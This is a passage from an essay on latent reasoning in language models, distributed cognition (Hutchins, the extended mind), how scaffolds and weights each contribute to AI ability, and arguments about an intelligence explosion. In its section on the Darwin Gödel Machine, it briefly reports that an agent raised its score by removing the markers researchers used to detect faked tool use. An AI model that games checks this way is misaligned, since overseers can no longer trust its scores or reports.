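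Some of the difficulty may come from the notation. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) points out that the digits are far apart only because they are written in a single line. With the digit products laid out in a grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 weights can multiply (GPT-2 Small has 117 million). Schoolchildren also use two dimensions when they line up columns, and doing so seems to greatly reduce how much the network has to learn.

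Theorists have begun to explain why gradual removal works. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a set of bits is odd or even. For eight bits, a network can combine the bits in pairs, then the four results in pairs, and then the last two to get the answer. Training removes the written intermediate results in blocks that match these levels, leaving only the answer. For 1,024 bits, there are 1,022 intermediate results to remove, but they fall into only nine levels. Zeros replace the removed results, which gives the network blank positions to work in, much like dots.

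### Feeding back activity instead of words

Gradually removing the written steps doesn't give the network more passes through its layers, so it has to fit the whole calculation into the layers it has. Latent reasoning can avoid this limit by feeding the network's own activity back in as input.

The best-known example is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. An ordinary model ends each forward pass by choosing a token, and the next pass starts from a list of numbers that represents that token. Coconut starts the next pass from the final layer's activity instead, without choosing a token. Its training begins with written steps and gradually replaces them with these "continuous thoughts", using a method like that of Deng and colleagues. In the original experiments, Coconut did worse than written steps on school mathematics but better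 on a logic task that required searching among several routes.

One would expect reasoning inside the network to help with search, because a pattern of activity can represent several possible next steps at once, while a written token commits the model to one. *Reasoning by superposition* (Hanlin Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea mathematically.

A looped model reuses its layers before it produces a token, so four layers used five times give it 20 stages in sequence. In Coconut, each continuous thought has its own position, so the model can still use earlier ones. A simple looped model replaces the old activity at each position with the new, as the 1980s networks did, though a looped transformer can spread its work over many positions.

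Looping is also closer to settling than an ordinary forward pass, because a loop can in principle continue until the network's activity is stable. *Solve the Loop* (2026) calls its networks "attractor models", after the mathematical term for a state that a changing system moves towards. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) and *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) also use loops as an alternative to written steps. The strongest argument for such models so far is the theoretical one about serial depth. It is much less clear how well they can replace written reasoning in the largest models.

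### Is this what imagining the notation meant?

The 1986 authors thought that practised people imagine the page and respond to what they see on it. Machines have several ways of doing without written steps, and they resemble this to different degrees:

| Case | Begins with written steps? | Returns results to the network as input? | Are those results symbols? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person imagining a sum, as the 1986 authors describe it | yes | yes | yes |
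| Claude adding 36 and 59 | apparently not | no | – |
| Multiplication after gradual removal | yes | no | – |
| Coconut | yes | yes | no |
| Looped models | not necessarily | yes | no |

Coconut's overall arrangement comes closest, because the model learns from written steps and then continues the loop internally. But a continuous thought isn't a prediction of what the model would have written, and it doesn't have to correspond to any symbol.

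Deng and colleagues' network better fits Smolensky's account, in which practice changes people's weights until they no longer need the rule. This is also internalisation, but without an imagined page. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), an earlier paper by Deng and others, makes a similar comparison with people who have learned something so well that they can skip the explicit steps.

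An ordinary chain of thought that nobody reads may be the closest equivalent to imagined notation. The model produces symbols, takes them back as input and responds to them, without a pen or a page. On this view, the chain counts as external because it passes through tokens outside the network's layers, but it serves much the same purpose as the imagined digits described in 1986.

Claude's addition is the hardest case for the proposal. If mental arithmetic were imagined writing, we would expect its steps to follow the written method, and Claude's don't. Claude isn't a person, so this can't refute a claim about people, but it shows that a network can learn from text full of written arithmetic and still develop its own method. It also suggests caution about people's reports of carrying a 1 in their heads, since Claude's report was equally plausible but didn't match its steps.

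### What discrete symbols provide

Writing a token forces the model to choose one symbol, which Nye and colleagues thought would keep small errors from building up. Activity that the network feeds back to itself is not corrected in this way. But choosing one symbol also discards whatever else the activity represented, including other lines of reasoning that Coconut might have kept open.

Symbols also make a method easier to learn. Each written step gives the network something definite to get right, and without such steps GPT-2 Small could hardly multiply four-digit numbers. A continuous thought has no correct version to train the network on. Both Coconut and Deng's network started from written steps, even though the aim was to remove them.

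A calculator can check a written step such as 7 × 6 = 42, and a different model can continue from it. Only a network with suitable weights can use a pattern of activity directly, so somebody would have to translate the pattern before a proof checker or another kind of model could use it. Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values at the dots in 82–94% of cases, but they used tasks with a few clear intermediate values, and another language model had to interpret the readings.

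A system can gain some of the speed while still writing out some of its steps. When Deng and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on problems with 11-digit numbers, it couldn't learn to do all the steps without writing them. When it still wrote some of them, it got more than 70% of the answers right and worked four times as fast as when it wrote every step.

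## Which unit reasons, and which part of it improves?

A language model's abilities can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, solved about twice as many competition problems when it could write out its reasoning as when it had to answer immediately. Only the lower score measures what the network can do without written steps, though people tend to credit "Claude" with both. Edwin Hutchins argued in 1995 that cognitive science had overlooked the same distinction in people.

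### What the ship's crew could do

*Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out the ship's position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks through a telescopic device and reported each one's direction by telephone. Another sailor wrote the directions in a log. A plotter then used a tool like a protractor to draw a line on the chart for each landmark. Three lines usually formed a small triangle, and the ship was somewhere inside it. The crew repeated this every few minutes.

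Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, quotes Hutchins's remark that each step is trivial for the person doing it, although together the steps compute the ship's position. The plotter doesn't need trigonometry, because anyone can see where pencil lines cross. Hutchins concludes that a person working with a tool has very different cognitive properties from the same person alone.

The book's last chapter turns this into a criticism of cognitive science. The argument goes roughly as follows:

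1. People navigate, do long multiplication and write formal proofs by working with symbols and tools outside their heads.
2. A person working with symbols and tools can have abilities very different from those of the person alone.
3. So even if a person with pencil and paper manipulates symbols according to rules, the processes inside the person's head may work in some other way.
4. Cognitive science ignored this possibility. It observed people working with symbols and attributed the properties of the whole arrangement to what was inside the person.
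5. It therefore had no good reason, from these observations, to put symbols and rules in the head.

Hutchins later called this a "fundamental category error" in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*. In *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, a UCSD guide for students, he says the error led the field to treat symbols in the head as the basic architecture of thought.

The history of computing helps explain how this could have happened. Turing based his idealised machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, so it reproduces what happens to the symbols. Researchers later used the computer as a model of the person's mind. In Hutchins's view, they had modelled the person, the paper and the rules of arithmetic together, and put the whole model inside the person. The sociologist Bruno Latour, writing in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), considers this the book's most extraordinary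 claim, because it means that computers may be good models of societies but poor models of minds.

Rumelhart and colleagues had reached a similar view by asking what a pattern-completing network would need in order to do logic, whereas Hutchins started with people doing a formal task and asked how much of the work they still had to do in their heads.

The argument works well against inferring that there are symbols in the head, but it doesn't show that there are none. When a shopkeeper multiplies large numbers with a calculator, we can't tell whether the shopkeeper knows how to multiply them unless we take the calculator away.

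Hutchins also admits that he wrote almost nothing in the book about the navigators as people, and that he gave a "profoundly incomplete answer" to how their abilities arise from working with their surroundings. His 2024 project with generative AI was partly an attempt to supply the missing account of the person.

### Could there be symbols in the head anyway?

The best-known defence of inner symbols, Vera and Simon's *Situated Action* (1993), came before the book. Vera and Simon were answering a group of researchers who explained intelligent behaviour mainly by people's interaction with their surroundings. Simon was one of the two people who proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis.

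They define a symbol as a pattern that stands for something and that the system can compare with other patterns. The pattern could consist of nerve cells, and the system needn't be conscious of it. When somebody sees a cat, perception creates an inner symbol for the animal, which gives access to what the person remembers about cats. Another inner symbol might stand for stroking the cat. The person can go straight from the first symbol to the second without planning.

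On this view, a person doing long multiplication still uses symbols in the head, even with the digits on paper. To write a 6 under 343 and 822, the person has to recognise the marks as digits, recall a product and produce the movement for a 6. Vera and Simon would say that each of these steps involves an inner symbol. They add that their tradition never ignored the environment, since a symbol system constantly takes in information and acts on the world. Their main evidence is that symbolic programs had simulated human thinking on many tasks over 35 years.

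Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, replied that they had confused the symbols people read with activity in the brain. People see and interpret written words, but not the activity of their own nerve cells. A scientist can describe that activity as a code, as a biologist can with DNA, but this does not show that the brain uses the code as people use writing. Clancey accepts that symbolic programs can describe behaviour well, but denies that this makes them the mechanism that produces it. He also objects that the definition is broad enough to include vending machines and cats, and so explains little about people.

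The definition is so broad that it weakens the defence. A pattern of activity in the 1986 room network can stand for a kitchen, and the network behaves differently when the pattern changes. That comes close to satisfying Vera and Simon's definition, yet the network was supposed to be an alternative to symbol systems. The dispute with the PDP group was over the narrower question of whether thoughts have parts that the mind rearranges according to rules.

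Language models show how both sides could be partly right. When Claude worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers found activity that stood for Texas, and changing that activity changed the answer. By Vera and Simon's standard, it is probably an inner symbol. But when Claude added 36 and 59, it didn't carry digits, the method it described afterwards. Someone who read only its explanation would have concluded that digits were being carried inside the network, which is the mistake Hutchins had in mind.

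### Is the paper part of the mind?

Building on Hutchins's work, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some objects outside the body are literally parts of a person's mind. Hutchins's argument doesn't require this claim.

One of Clark and Chalmers's examples comes from the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination but only about 300 with a button, including about 200 to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often press the button to check whether a shape will fit, not only to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers ask us to imagine a brain implant that does the same job as the button. If rotating the shape with the implant would count as thinking, they see no good reason to deny that rotating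 it with the button does too.

Their other well-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. Otto looks up a museum's address in his notebook, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto already believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up.

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, reply with an example much like the one from 1986: multiplying 347 by 957 either mentally or on paper. They agree that paper makes the work faster and more reliable. But they think paper helps the mind without becoming part of it, much as garden shears help an arm without becoming muscle.

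Adams and Aizawa give two conditions that a thinking process has to meet. First, it must involve states that have meaning in their own right, unlike the digit 6, which means six only because people have agreed that it does. Second, it must belong to the right causal kind. Recalling a product and rubbing graphite onto paper are physically very different, even if both are steps in the same calculation. Adams and Aizawa claim only that thinking doesn't in fact extend outside the skull, not that it never could. Digestion, for comparison, does extend outside the body in spiders that inject enzymes into their prey.

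Being closely connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it either. A metal strip in a thermostat controls the heating by expanding, but only the strip expands. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Adams and Aizawa, opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Adams and Aizawa call this mistake the "coupling-constitution fallacy".

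Clark (2006) finds the name useful but doesn't accept that his view commits the fallacy. A defender of the extended mind can point out that no single nerve cell thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either. The claim is about the mathematician, pencil and paper together. That answers the joke, but Clark still needs a way to decide which connected things belong to the mind. He suggests that the person must have the object reliably available, trust what it contains and be able to use it easily. Otto's notebook passes this test, but a sheet of paper used for one sum may not.

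The two sides also disagree about imagined diagrams, which matter for the 1986 account of syllogisms. Clark notes that overlapping circles represent overlapping groups only by convention, yet people can imagine such circles while they reason. So at least some genuine thinking seems to use meanings set by convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains only how people came to have such images. Nobody could imagine a car before cars were invented, but that doesn't make the meaning of a mental image of a car conventional. If they are right, a notation's status changes when people learn to imagine it, even though it serves the same purpose as before.

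Hutchins's argument relies on the premise that people with tools can have different abilities from people alone. Adams and Aizawa accept that premise, and say that someone doing a sum with pencil and paper uses a different set of mental capacities from someone doing it mentally. The argument therefore doesn't depend on who wins this dispute. Blomberg separates the claim that a crew and its instruments compute a position from the claims that someone's mind extends into the chart and that the crew as a whole is a kind of agent. One can accept the first without the other two, though Hutchins seems to hold all three.

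### Tools and other people

In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, Cosma Shalizi doubts that the navigation study threatens the traditional view. He argues that ordinary symbol-processing individuals could do everything Hutchins describes, because they would sensibly divide a hard job into easy ones and use tools for the parts that people find difficult. He also thinks that the chart represents the ship's position to the sailor who reads it, and sees no need to say that it represents anything to the ship.

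This is a fair objection to using the crew as evidence against inner symbols, but it doesn't justify the inference that Hutchins criticised. If the observations fit both a head full of symbols and a head that completes patterns, we can't use them to determine which kind the sailors have.

In a companion note, The Bactra Review's *Cognition in the Wild*, Shalizi objects to a passage from Vygotsky that Hutchins quotes with approval. Vygotsky held that every higher mental function was external before it was internal, and that "external" here means "social". Shalizi answers that a person who marks a trail with pebbles or counts on their fingers is using something external alone. Face recognition was presumably never external, and people need a good deal of inner equipment before they can deal with anyone. Showing that a mental process used to be external also requires evidence about its history,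 beyond an examination of the process as it is now.

The 1986 proposal mostly survives this objection because it needs symbols that a person can see or imagine, and one person can use them alone. Most notations still come from other people. Similarly, a model can write a chain of thought that nobody else reads, so using the text is not a social process, but the model learned to write it from text that people wrote.

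Button (1997), in *Book Review*, doubts that it helps to describe a crew as a computer, and thinks Hutchins's account of the sailors' work would be just as good without the language of computation. This may be right for the navigators, but it is less convincing for a language model and its scaffold, where every part really is a computation and engineers can replace one part without changing the others.

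### The same network with and without the page

What a person's brain can do alone is hard to test, because someone without paper can still imagine writing on it, and nobody can remove the effects of years of schooling. Researchers can test a language model this way by keeping its weights the same and preventing it from writing any steps.

The results support the premise about tools. GPT-4, for example, was far better at multiplying four-digit numbers when it wrote out the working. The network probably contained procedures for smaller steps and the ability to find the next one, though somebody who saw only the written answers might have concluded that it contained a procedure for the whole multiplication.

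The opposite conclusion would be just as hasty. After Deng and colleagues gradually removed their network's written steps, it could give the products of nine-digit numbers directly, so in that case the network did carry out the procedure internally. A correct answer doesn't show whether a network needed written steps, and neither does correct written working if the network could have done without it.

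Adams and Aizawa's criteria don't settle where the reasoning takes place in a language model. In their view, a machine that went through exactly the same steps as a person would not be thinking unless its states had meaning in their own right. If a model's internal activity fails that test, neither the network nor the text is thinking, but the two are still distinct. The boundary between network and text is also less clear than the one between a brain and a sheet of paper, because later tokens can draw on the network's earlier activity as well as on the text.

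The sensible unit for measuring ability is whatever was running at the time, and choosing it doesn't require deciding what counts as a "mind". A score for direct answers belongs to the weights and the instructions in the prompt. A score for written reasoning also depends on how much the model could write. If the model had a code interpreter, the score belongs to the two together.

### The parts that can improve

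A system of this kind can get better in at least five ways:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights | further training makes the network more likely to write the correct next step |
| Length of reasoning | the model writes more steps, or tries the problem several times |
| Notation | digits in columns replace digits in a single line |
| Tools and checkers | an interpreter runs the model's program, or Lean checks its proof |
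| Organisation | one model plans, others work on parts of the problem, and a person reviews the result |

Organisation has a separate row because the same workers can do better or worse depending on who sees what, and when. Hutchins tested this with simulated communities of connectionist networks that had to agree on an interpretation of some evidence, and found that more communication was not always better. If every network receives the others' interpretations from the start, they can all settle on the same one before the evidence has had much influence, whereas networks that work alone for a while may detect different features of the evidence. Even if every network in the group were identical, changing the timing of their messages would still change the result.

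The crew also had to reorganise when a mechanical failure interrupted the normal routine. The same sailors, on the same ship, found a new way of dividing up the work and soon settled into it. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins later urged researchers to pay less attention to single cases of a person with a tool and more to the whole system of cultural practices around them.

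### A task of 100 steps

Improvements to different parts can have almost the same effect. Suppose that a task takes 100 steps, that each has a 99% chance of being right, and that one mistake ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the system completes the task 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37%. Here are four ways to improve that:

| Change | Steps and accuracy | Task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
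| None | 100 steps at 99% | 37% |
| Better weights | 100 steps at 99.9% | 90% |
| Better notation | 20 steps at 99% | 82% |
| A checker that catches nine errors in ten, with one retry | 100 steps at 99.891% | 90% |
| Five separate attempts, with a reliable test of the final answer | 100 steps at 99%, up to five times | 90% |

The figure for the checker comes from adding the two ways in which a step can turn out right. The network gets it right immediately 99% of the time. Otherwise it makes a mistake, the checker catches the mistake, and the network gets it right on the second try:

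0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.99891

The checker in this example never rejects a correct step. It triggers fewer than one retry on average over the whole task, so it adds very little reasoning. Five complete attempts could take up to 500 steps.

Someone who saw only the success rate rise from 37% to 90% couldn't tell which of these changes caused it. They might say "the model got better at reasoning" even if the network hadn't changed. This is the mistake Hutchins described, applied to a change in ability instead of the ability itself.

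Each improvement also depends on an assumption that could fail. A notation helps only if it removes work. If it just combines every five steps into one, each larger step has a 95.1% chance of being right, and the task still succeeds 37% of the time. The school method of multiplication removes work by replacing part of the calculation with a rule about where to start each row.

Retries work less well if the network tends to repeat its mistakes. If it corrects only half the errors the checker catches, each step is right 99.45% of the time and the whole task 58% of the time. Better weights don't have this problem and may also help with tasks that have no checker.

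Improving one part at a time doesn't show how to divide the credit between the parts. Suppose the system gets both the better weights and the checker, so that it succeeds about 99% of the time. Whichever improvement comes first adds 53 percentage points, and the other adds only 9. The gain comes from the combination, so any rule for dividing it would be partly arbitrary. The number of errors that get through is more informative. It starts at an average of one per task, and each improvement divides it by roughly ten, in either order.

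### Better scaffolds around the same weights

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that scaffolds alone can make a large difference. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues let a coding agent improve its own scaffold. The agent began with simple tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system chose an agent from its collection, examined a record of how that agent had done on a programming problem, and proposed a change to the agent's code. It then tested the changed agent and kept it if it still worked. Because the system kept many versions, later rounds could build on ideas that hadn't helped much at first.

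After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of problems from SWE-bench, which uses real faults in software projects, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' new code gave them better ways to view and edit files, and made them produce several solutions and choose between them. The weights of the underlying language models didn't change. Agents with the new code also did better when the researchers replaced the language model with another one.

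However, the starting point was low. Anthropic had already reported 49% on the full set of 500 problems, using the same version of Claude and a simple scaffold written by people. The experiment therefore shows that a model can find on its own roughly what engineers had found, which is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model went far beyond them. The network also wrote every change to the scaffold, so a better network might have found better changes.

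A checker helps only if the system can't pass by changing the checker. Researchers asked one agent to stop pretending to use tools, and it improved its score by removing the markers they used to detect the pretence.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies a similar method to mathematics and engineering. Gemini models propose changes to a program, a separate evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best programs go into later prompts as examples. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49.

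The AlphaEvolve researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Results got worse when they stopped feeding earlier programs back into the search, when they left useful background out of the prompts, and when they used only a smaller language model. So the results depended on both the network and the scaffold.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks also depend on the scaffold. In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton reported results on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the findings of scientific papers from their code. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark's own scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Kapoor then checked the answers by hand and found that some correct ones had been marked wrong. Fixing the grading raised the score to 95% with no change to the weights or the scaffold.

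In *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (2026), the software company LangChain reported that it had raised GPT-5.2-Codex's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the scaffold. The new scaffold told the model to test its work, stopped it from finishing before it had done so, and warned it when it kept editing the same file. Using the longest reasoning setting throughout lowered the score to 53.9%, compared with 63.6% on the next setting down, because the agent often ran out of time.

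Gains from organising models into a group are harder to isolate. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one Claude model that divides a question among several others, which search for information at the same time. The group did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 on the company's own test. But on BrowseComp, a public test of finding information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The group may have done well largely because it used more tokens. Isolating the effect of organisation would require giving a single model the same number of tokens, although it might not be able to use them all within its input limit.

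People chose to publish these examples, so their gains are probably larger than the typical gain from changing a scaffold. But the examples show that one set of weights can produce results as different as those of two separate models.

### How gains move into the weights

Training can turn an improvement made outside the network into a better network. *STaR* (2022), by Eric Zelikman, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues, gives a simple method:

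1. Let the model write reasoning and an answer for each problem in a large set.
2. Keep the reasoning that led to correct answers.
3. For the problems it got wrong, show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there.
4. Train the model on everything kept, and repeat.

With this method, a model with 6 billion weights scored 72.5% on a test of everyday knowledge. The same model scored 36.6% when it imitated worked examples in the prompt, and 60.0% after training on answers without reasoning. People did not have to write reasoning for the whole set, but they did supply the correct answers used for checking.

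A smaller model can do better by learning from a stronger model's successful chains than by finding its own through trial and error. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight model on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, and the model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. A model of the same size that learned by trial and error, as R1-Zero had, scored 47.0%.

Formal checkers can also supply training examples. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad, trained on proofs that Lean had accepted. For the hardest problems, it also generated many variations during the competition and trained on those, so it was learning from a problem while still working on it.

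In the 100-step example, the checker first raises the success rate from 37% to 90% without changing the weights. Suppose that training on the corrected work then makes the network 99.9% accurate at each step. The network would now succeed 90% of the time without the checker, so the improvement that began in the scaffold is now in the weights. Keeping the checker would raise the success rate to 99% and provide better material for the next round of training.

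Smolensky expected practice to change people's connection weights in much the same way. But a model trained with STaR still writes out its reasoning, unlike the network that Deng and colleagues trained to multiply. Training changes how well the model uses written steps, but it still needs them.

Improvements can also move the other way. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a network's programming ability to build tools that other networks could use. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices has been published, and people can follow it without Gemini. AlphaEvolve also used a network to improve software that helps produce later networks. It sped up one of Gemini's training programs by an average of 23%, which shortened the whole training process by 1%.

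Which part improved is clear only for a particular comparison. Researchers can run the old weights in the new scaffold and the new weights in the old one, and see what each change does. Over several years, the answer depends on how people divide the system into parts, because the weights may already contain the benefits of earlier checkers and scaffolds.

Training can't build every gain into the network. A network can't learn today's weather by training on last month's successful searches, and it can't fit an arbitrarily long calculation into a fixed number of layers. If none of its attempts succeed, training on successes gives it nothing to learn from. A network trained on millions of proofs accepted by Lean may rarely write an invalid step, but mathematicians who want certainty will still run its proofs through Lean.

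## Does dependence on inherited notation slow a takeoff?

If much of a system's reasoning ability lies outside its network, improving the network may not be enough to produce an intelligence explosion. The sceptical argument goes roughly like this:

1. Long chains of formal reasoning depend on notations.
2. Good notations are hard to invent, and cultures accumulate them slowly.
3. A system that improves only its own network gets better at using the notations it inherited, but gains no new ones.
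4. So its ability rises until it has got what it can out of those notations, and then levels off.

The second premise is close to the view in the 1986 paper that inventing notations might be the highest intellectual ability people have. But even if all three premises are true, progress could level off far above present human ability, because nobody knows how much a better network could do with the notations we already have. The third premise is also a restriction that few engineers would accept, now that coding agents can rewrite their own tools.

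### One machine or a whole civilisation

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

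Good thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but left open how quickly each later machine would follow. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first machine needs 24 months to design its successor, and that each successor designs twice as fast as the machine before it. The designs take 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never adds up to more than 48. Any number of improvements would fit into four years, which is why "explosion" is the right word. This depends on the machines improving faster than the problem gets harder. If each machine is also twice as hard to improve on as the last, every design takes 24 months and there is no explosion.

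François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that arguments for such an explosion wrongly focus on the individual mind. A person's ability to solve problems depends only partly on their brain, and most of the rest is in language, books, tools and institutions. None of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed a mind better than their own. In Chollet's view, it is civilisation that improves itself, and it has done so for a long time without exploding. Chollet thought science had advanced at a fairly steady rate even while the number of scientists grew exponentially, because fields get harder and researchers spend more effort keeping up with each other.

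Chollet's estimate of scientific progress depends on how one measures the importance of a discovery, which is largely a matter of judgement. Another objection is that a better brain can make an enormous difference to what an individual gets out of the same civilisation. A chimpanzee raised among people, books and schools, for example, doesn't learn long division.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at inventing notations, so the sceptical argument can't refute Good's claim about what such a machine would do. It is at most evidence that the machine is further away than progress in networks implies. The civilisation in Chollet's argument includes any AI systems that people build. If these systems did most of the research, civilisation's past rate of progress would be a poor guide to its future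 rate.

### Networks that leave notes for the next generation

In *Learning in the Cultural Process*, Hutchins and Hazlehurst (1991) simulated a population whose ability improves even though its members don't. The simulation starts from an imagined band of hunter-gatherers who collect shellfish at very low tides, which come at new moon and full moon. But judging the tide takes hours of watching the sea, and clouds often hide the moon, so one person may never observe both often enough to notice the connection.

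The networks in the simulation had to learn this rule:

| Moon | One half lit | Other half lit | Difference between high and low tide |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 0 | large |
| First quarter | 1 | 0 | small |
| Full | 1 | 1 | large |
| Third quarter | 0 | 1 | small |

The tide depends on whether the two halves of the moon match, so neither half predicts it alone. The network needs many examples to learn this. The simulated moon's cycle lasted 28 days, including the stages in between.

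Each of the 20 "citizens" had a task network that predicted the tide from the moon, plus two language networks, one for words about the moon and one for words about the tide. The language networks worked by pattern completion. Given the word for a full moon, they filled in what a full moon looks like, and given the sight, they filled in the word. Hutchins and Hazlehurst supplied the language and trained these networks on it in advance. A citizen's life then went as follows:

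1. It chose one artefact left by the previous generation. An artefact was a list of four pairs of symbols, each pairing a phase of the moon with a tide.
2. The language networks turned the symbols into imagined moons and tides, and the task network learned from these for 3,000 trials.
3. The task network learned from 260 trials with real moons and tides.
4. The citizen wrote a new artefact with its own prediction for each of the four main phases, and died.

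The next generation started with random weights, so only the artefacts connected one generation with the next. Hutchins and Hazlehurst had also checked how well a network could learn from real moons and tides alone. It had almost no chance with fewer than about 1,800 trials, so 260 were far too few for a network to discover the rule that way.

The first artefacts contained nothing useful, and nobody in the early generations learned to predict the tides. When citizens tended to choose artefacts by authors who had predicted well, almost everyone could predict the tides within 50 generations. When they chose at random, the population still improved, but less and more slowly. Bad artefacts diluted good ones, and the community could lose part of what it had known.

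Citizens from late generations did better than those from early ones entirely because of what earlier citizens had written. The design of their networks and the amount of training were the same, though somebody who tested one citizen from each period might conclude that the later one had a better network. The simulation therefore supports the sceptic's view that ability can depend heavily on an inheritance outside the learner.

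The simulation doesn't support the claim that such an inheritance must grow slowly. A generation in it is one step of a program, so fifty generations take only as long as the computer needs to run them, whereas fifty human generations take more than a thousand years. The simulation also doesn't show a notation improving, because the citizens used the same language throughout and only the accuracy of what they wrote in it changed. They had just one rule to discover and nothing left to learn once their artefacts were right, so we can't infer from the simulation whether gains of this kind would keep accelerating.

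But two of its features matter for AI. The citizens needed some contact with real moons and tides, because otherwise they would only have passed on one another's guesses. They also did much better when they could tell good artefacts from bad ones.

### Can AI systems invent representations?

Networks can invent simple vocabularies. Hutchins later described simulated communities that came to share a set of words without being taught them. The method increased mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It was formally the same as a method that Hinton and a colleague had found for parts of the brain learning to communicate. However, agreeing on names is much easier than inventing a notation like place value.

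A harder case comes from October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on one day. Aaronson (2026) discusses the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. Computer scientists take this to mean that no fast algorithm can do it in every case.

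Proofs in this area often use a code, a way of writing a small piece of information as a much longer string that somebody can check by looking at only a few places. The best-known example is the long code. To record a choice among three options, it lists all eight strings of three bits and takes one bit from each, which is the first bit for option 1, the second for option 2 and the third for option 3:

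```
strings:    000  001  010  011  100  101  110  111
option 1:    0    0    0    0    1    1    1    1
option 2:    0    0    1    1    0    0    1    1
option 3:    0    1    0    1    0    1    0    1
```

Two bits would be enough to name the option, but the longer notation allows a noise test. The checker picks one of the eight strings, changes each of its bits with a small probability, and compares the entries for the old and new strings. In a proper codeword the entries usually match, because they depend on a single bit, which probably hasn't changed. Entries that depended on many bits would match less often.

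Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", with its own noise test and a recursive construction, instead of using the long code or a later alternative called the short code. This was a first impression from the evening of the release, but Moshkovitz knew the existing codes well and was in a good position to recognise a new one.

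So the claim that AI systems can't invent representations at all looks false, but it's harder to say whether they can invent good notations. The new code has so far been used in only one proof, whereas place value has helped with many problems that its inventors never thought of. Moshkovitz suspects that a different code would give a more natural proof. She also found the paper too badly written to read without AI help, and had OpenAI's model Astra piece together the properties of one component from statements scattered through it. People may therefore be slow to learn anything from the new code, but another AI system could apparently use the paper already.

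The proof also drew on decades of human work. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists heard rumours of the proof and hurried to publish a milestone result of their own. An AI result from that May depended even more plainly on existing ideas. An OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 "unit distance" conjecture, and Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. People substantially improved on it within weeks. Applying an old idea in a new area is also a kind of invention, and it can achieve a lot without new notation.

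Formal mathematics is a more direct test of whether AI systems add to the inheritance. Once somebody defines a concept or proves a theorem in Lean, every later proof can use it by name. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Mathlib, the main library that people had built in Lean over about eight years, had roughly two million lines in 2025.

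The number of lines shows how fast AI systems can write formal mathematics, but it is weak evidence of whether they invent useful concepts. A good concept usually makes proofs shorter, so 17.4 million lines might even mean that the models used few of them. Better evidence would be later proofs on other subjects that use the definitions in this one.

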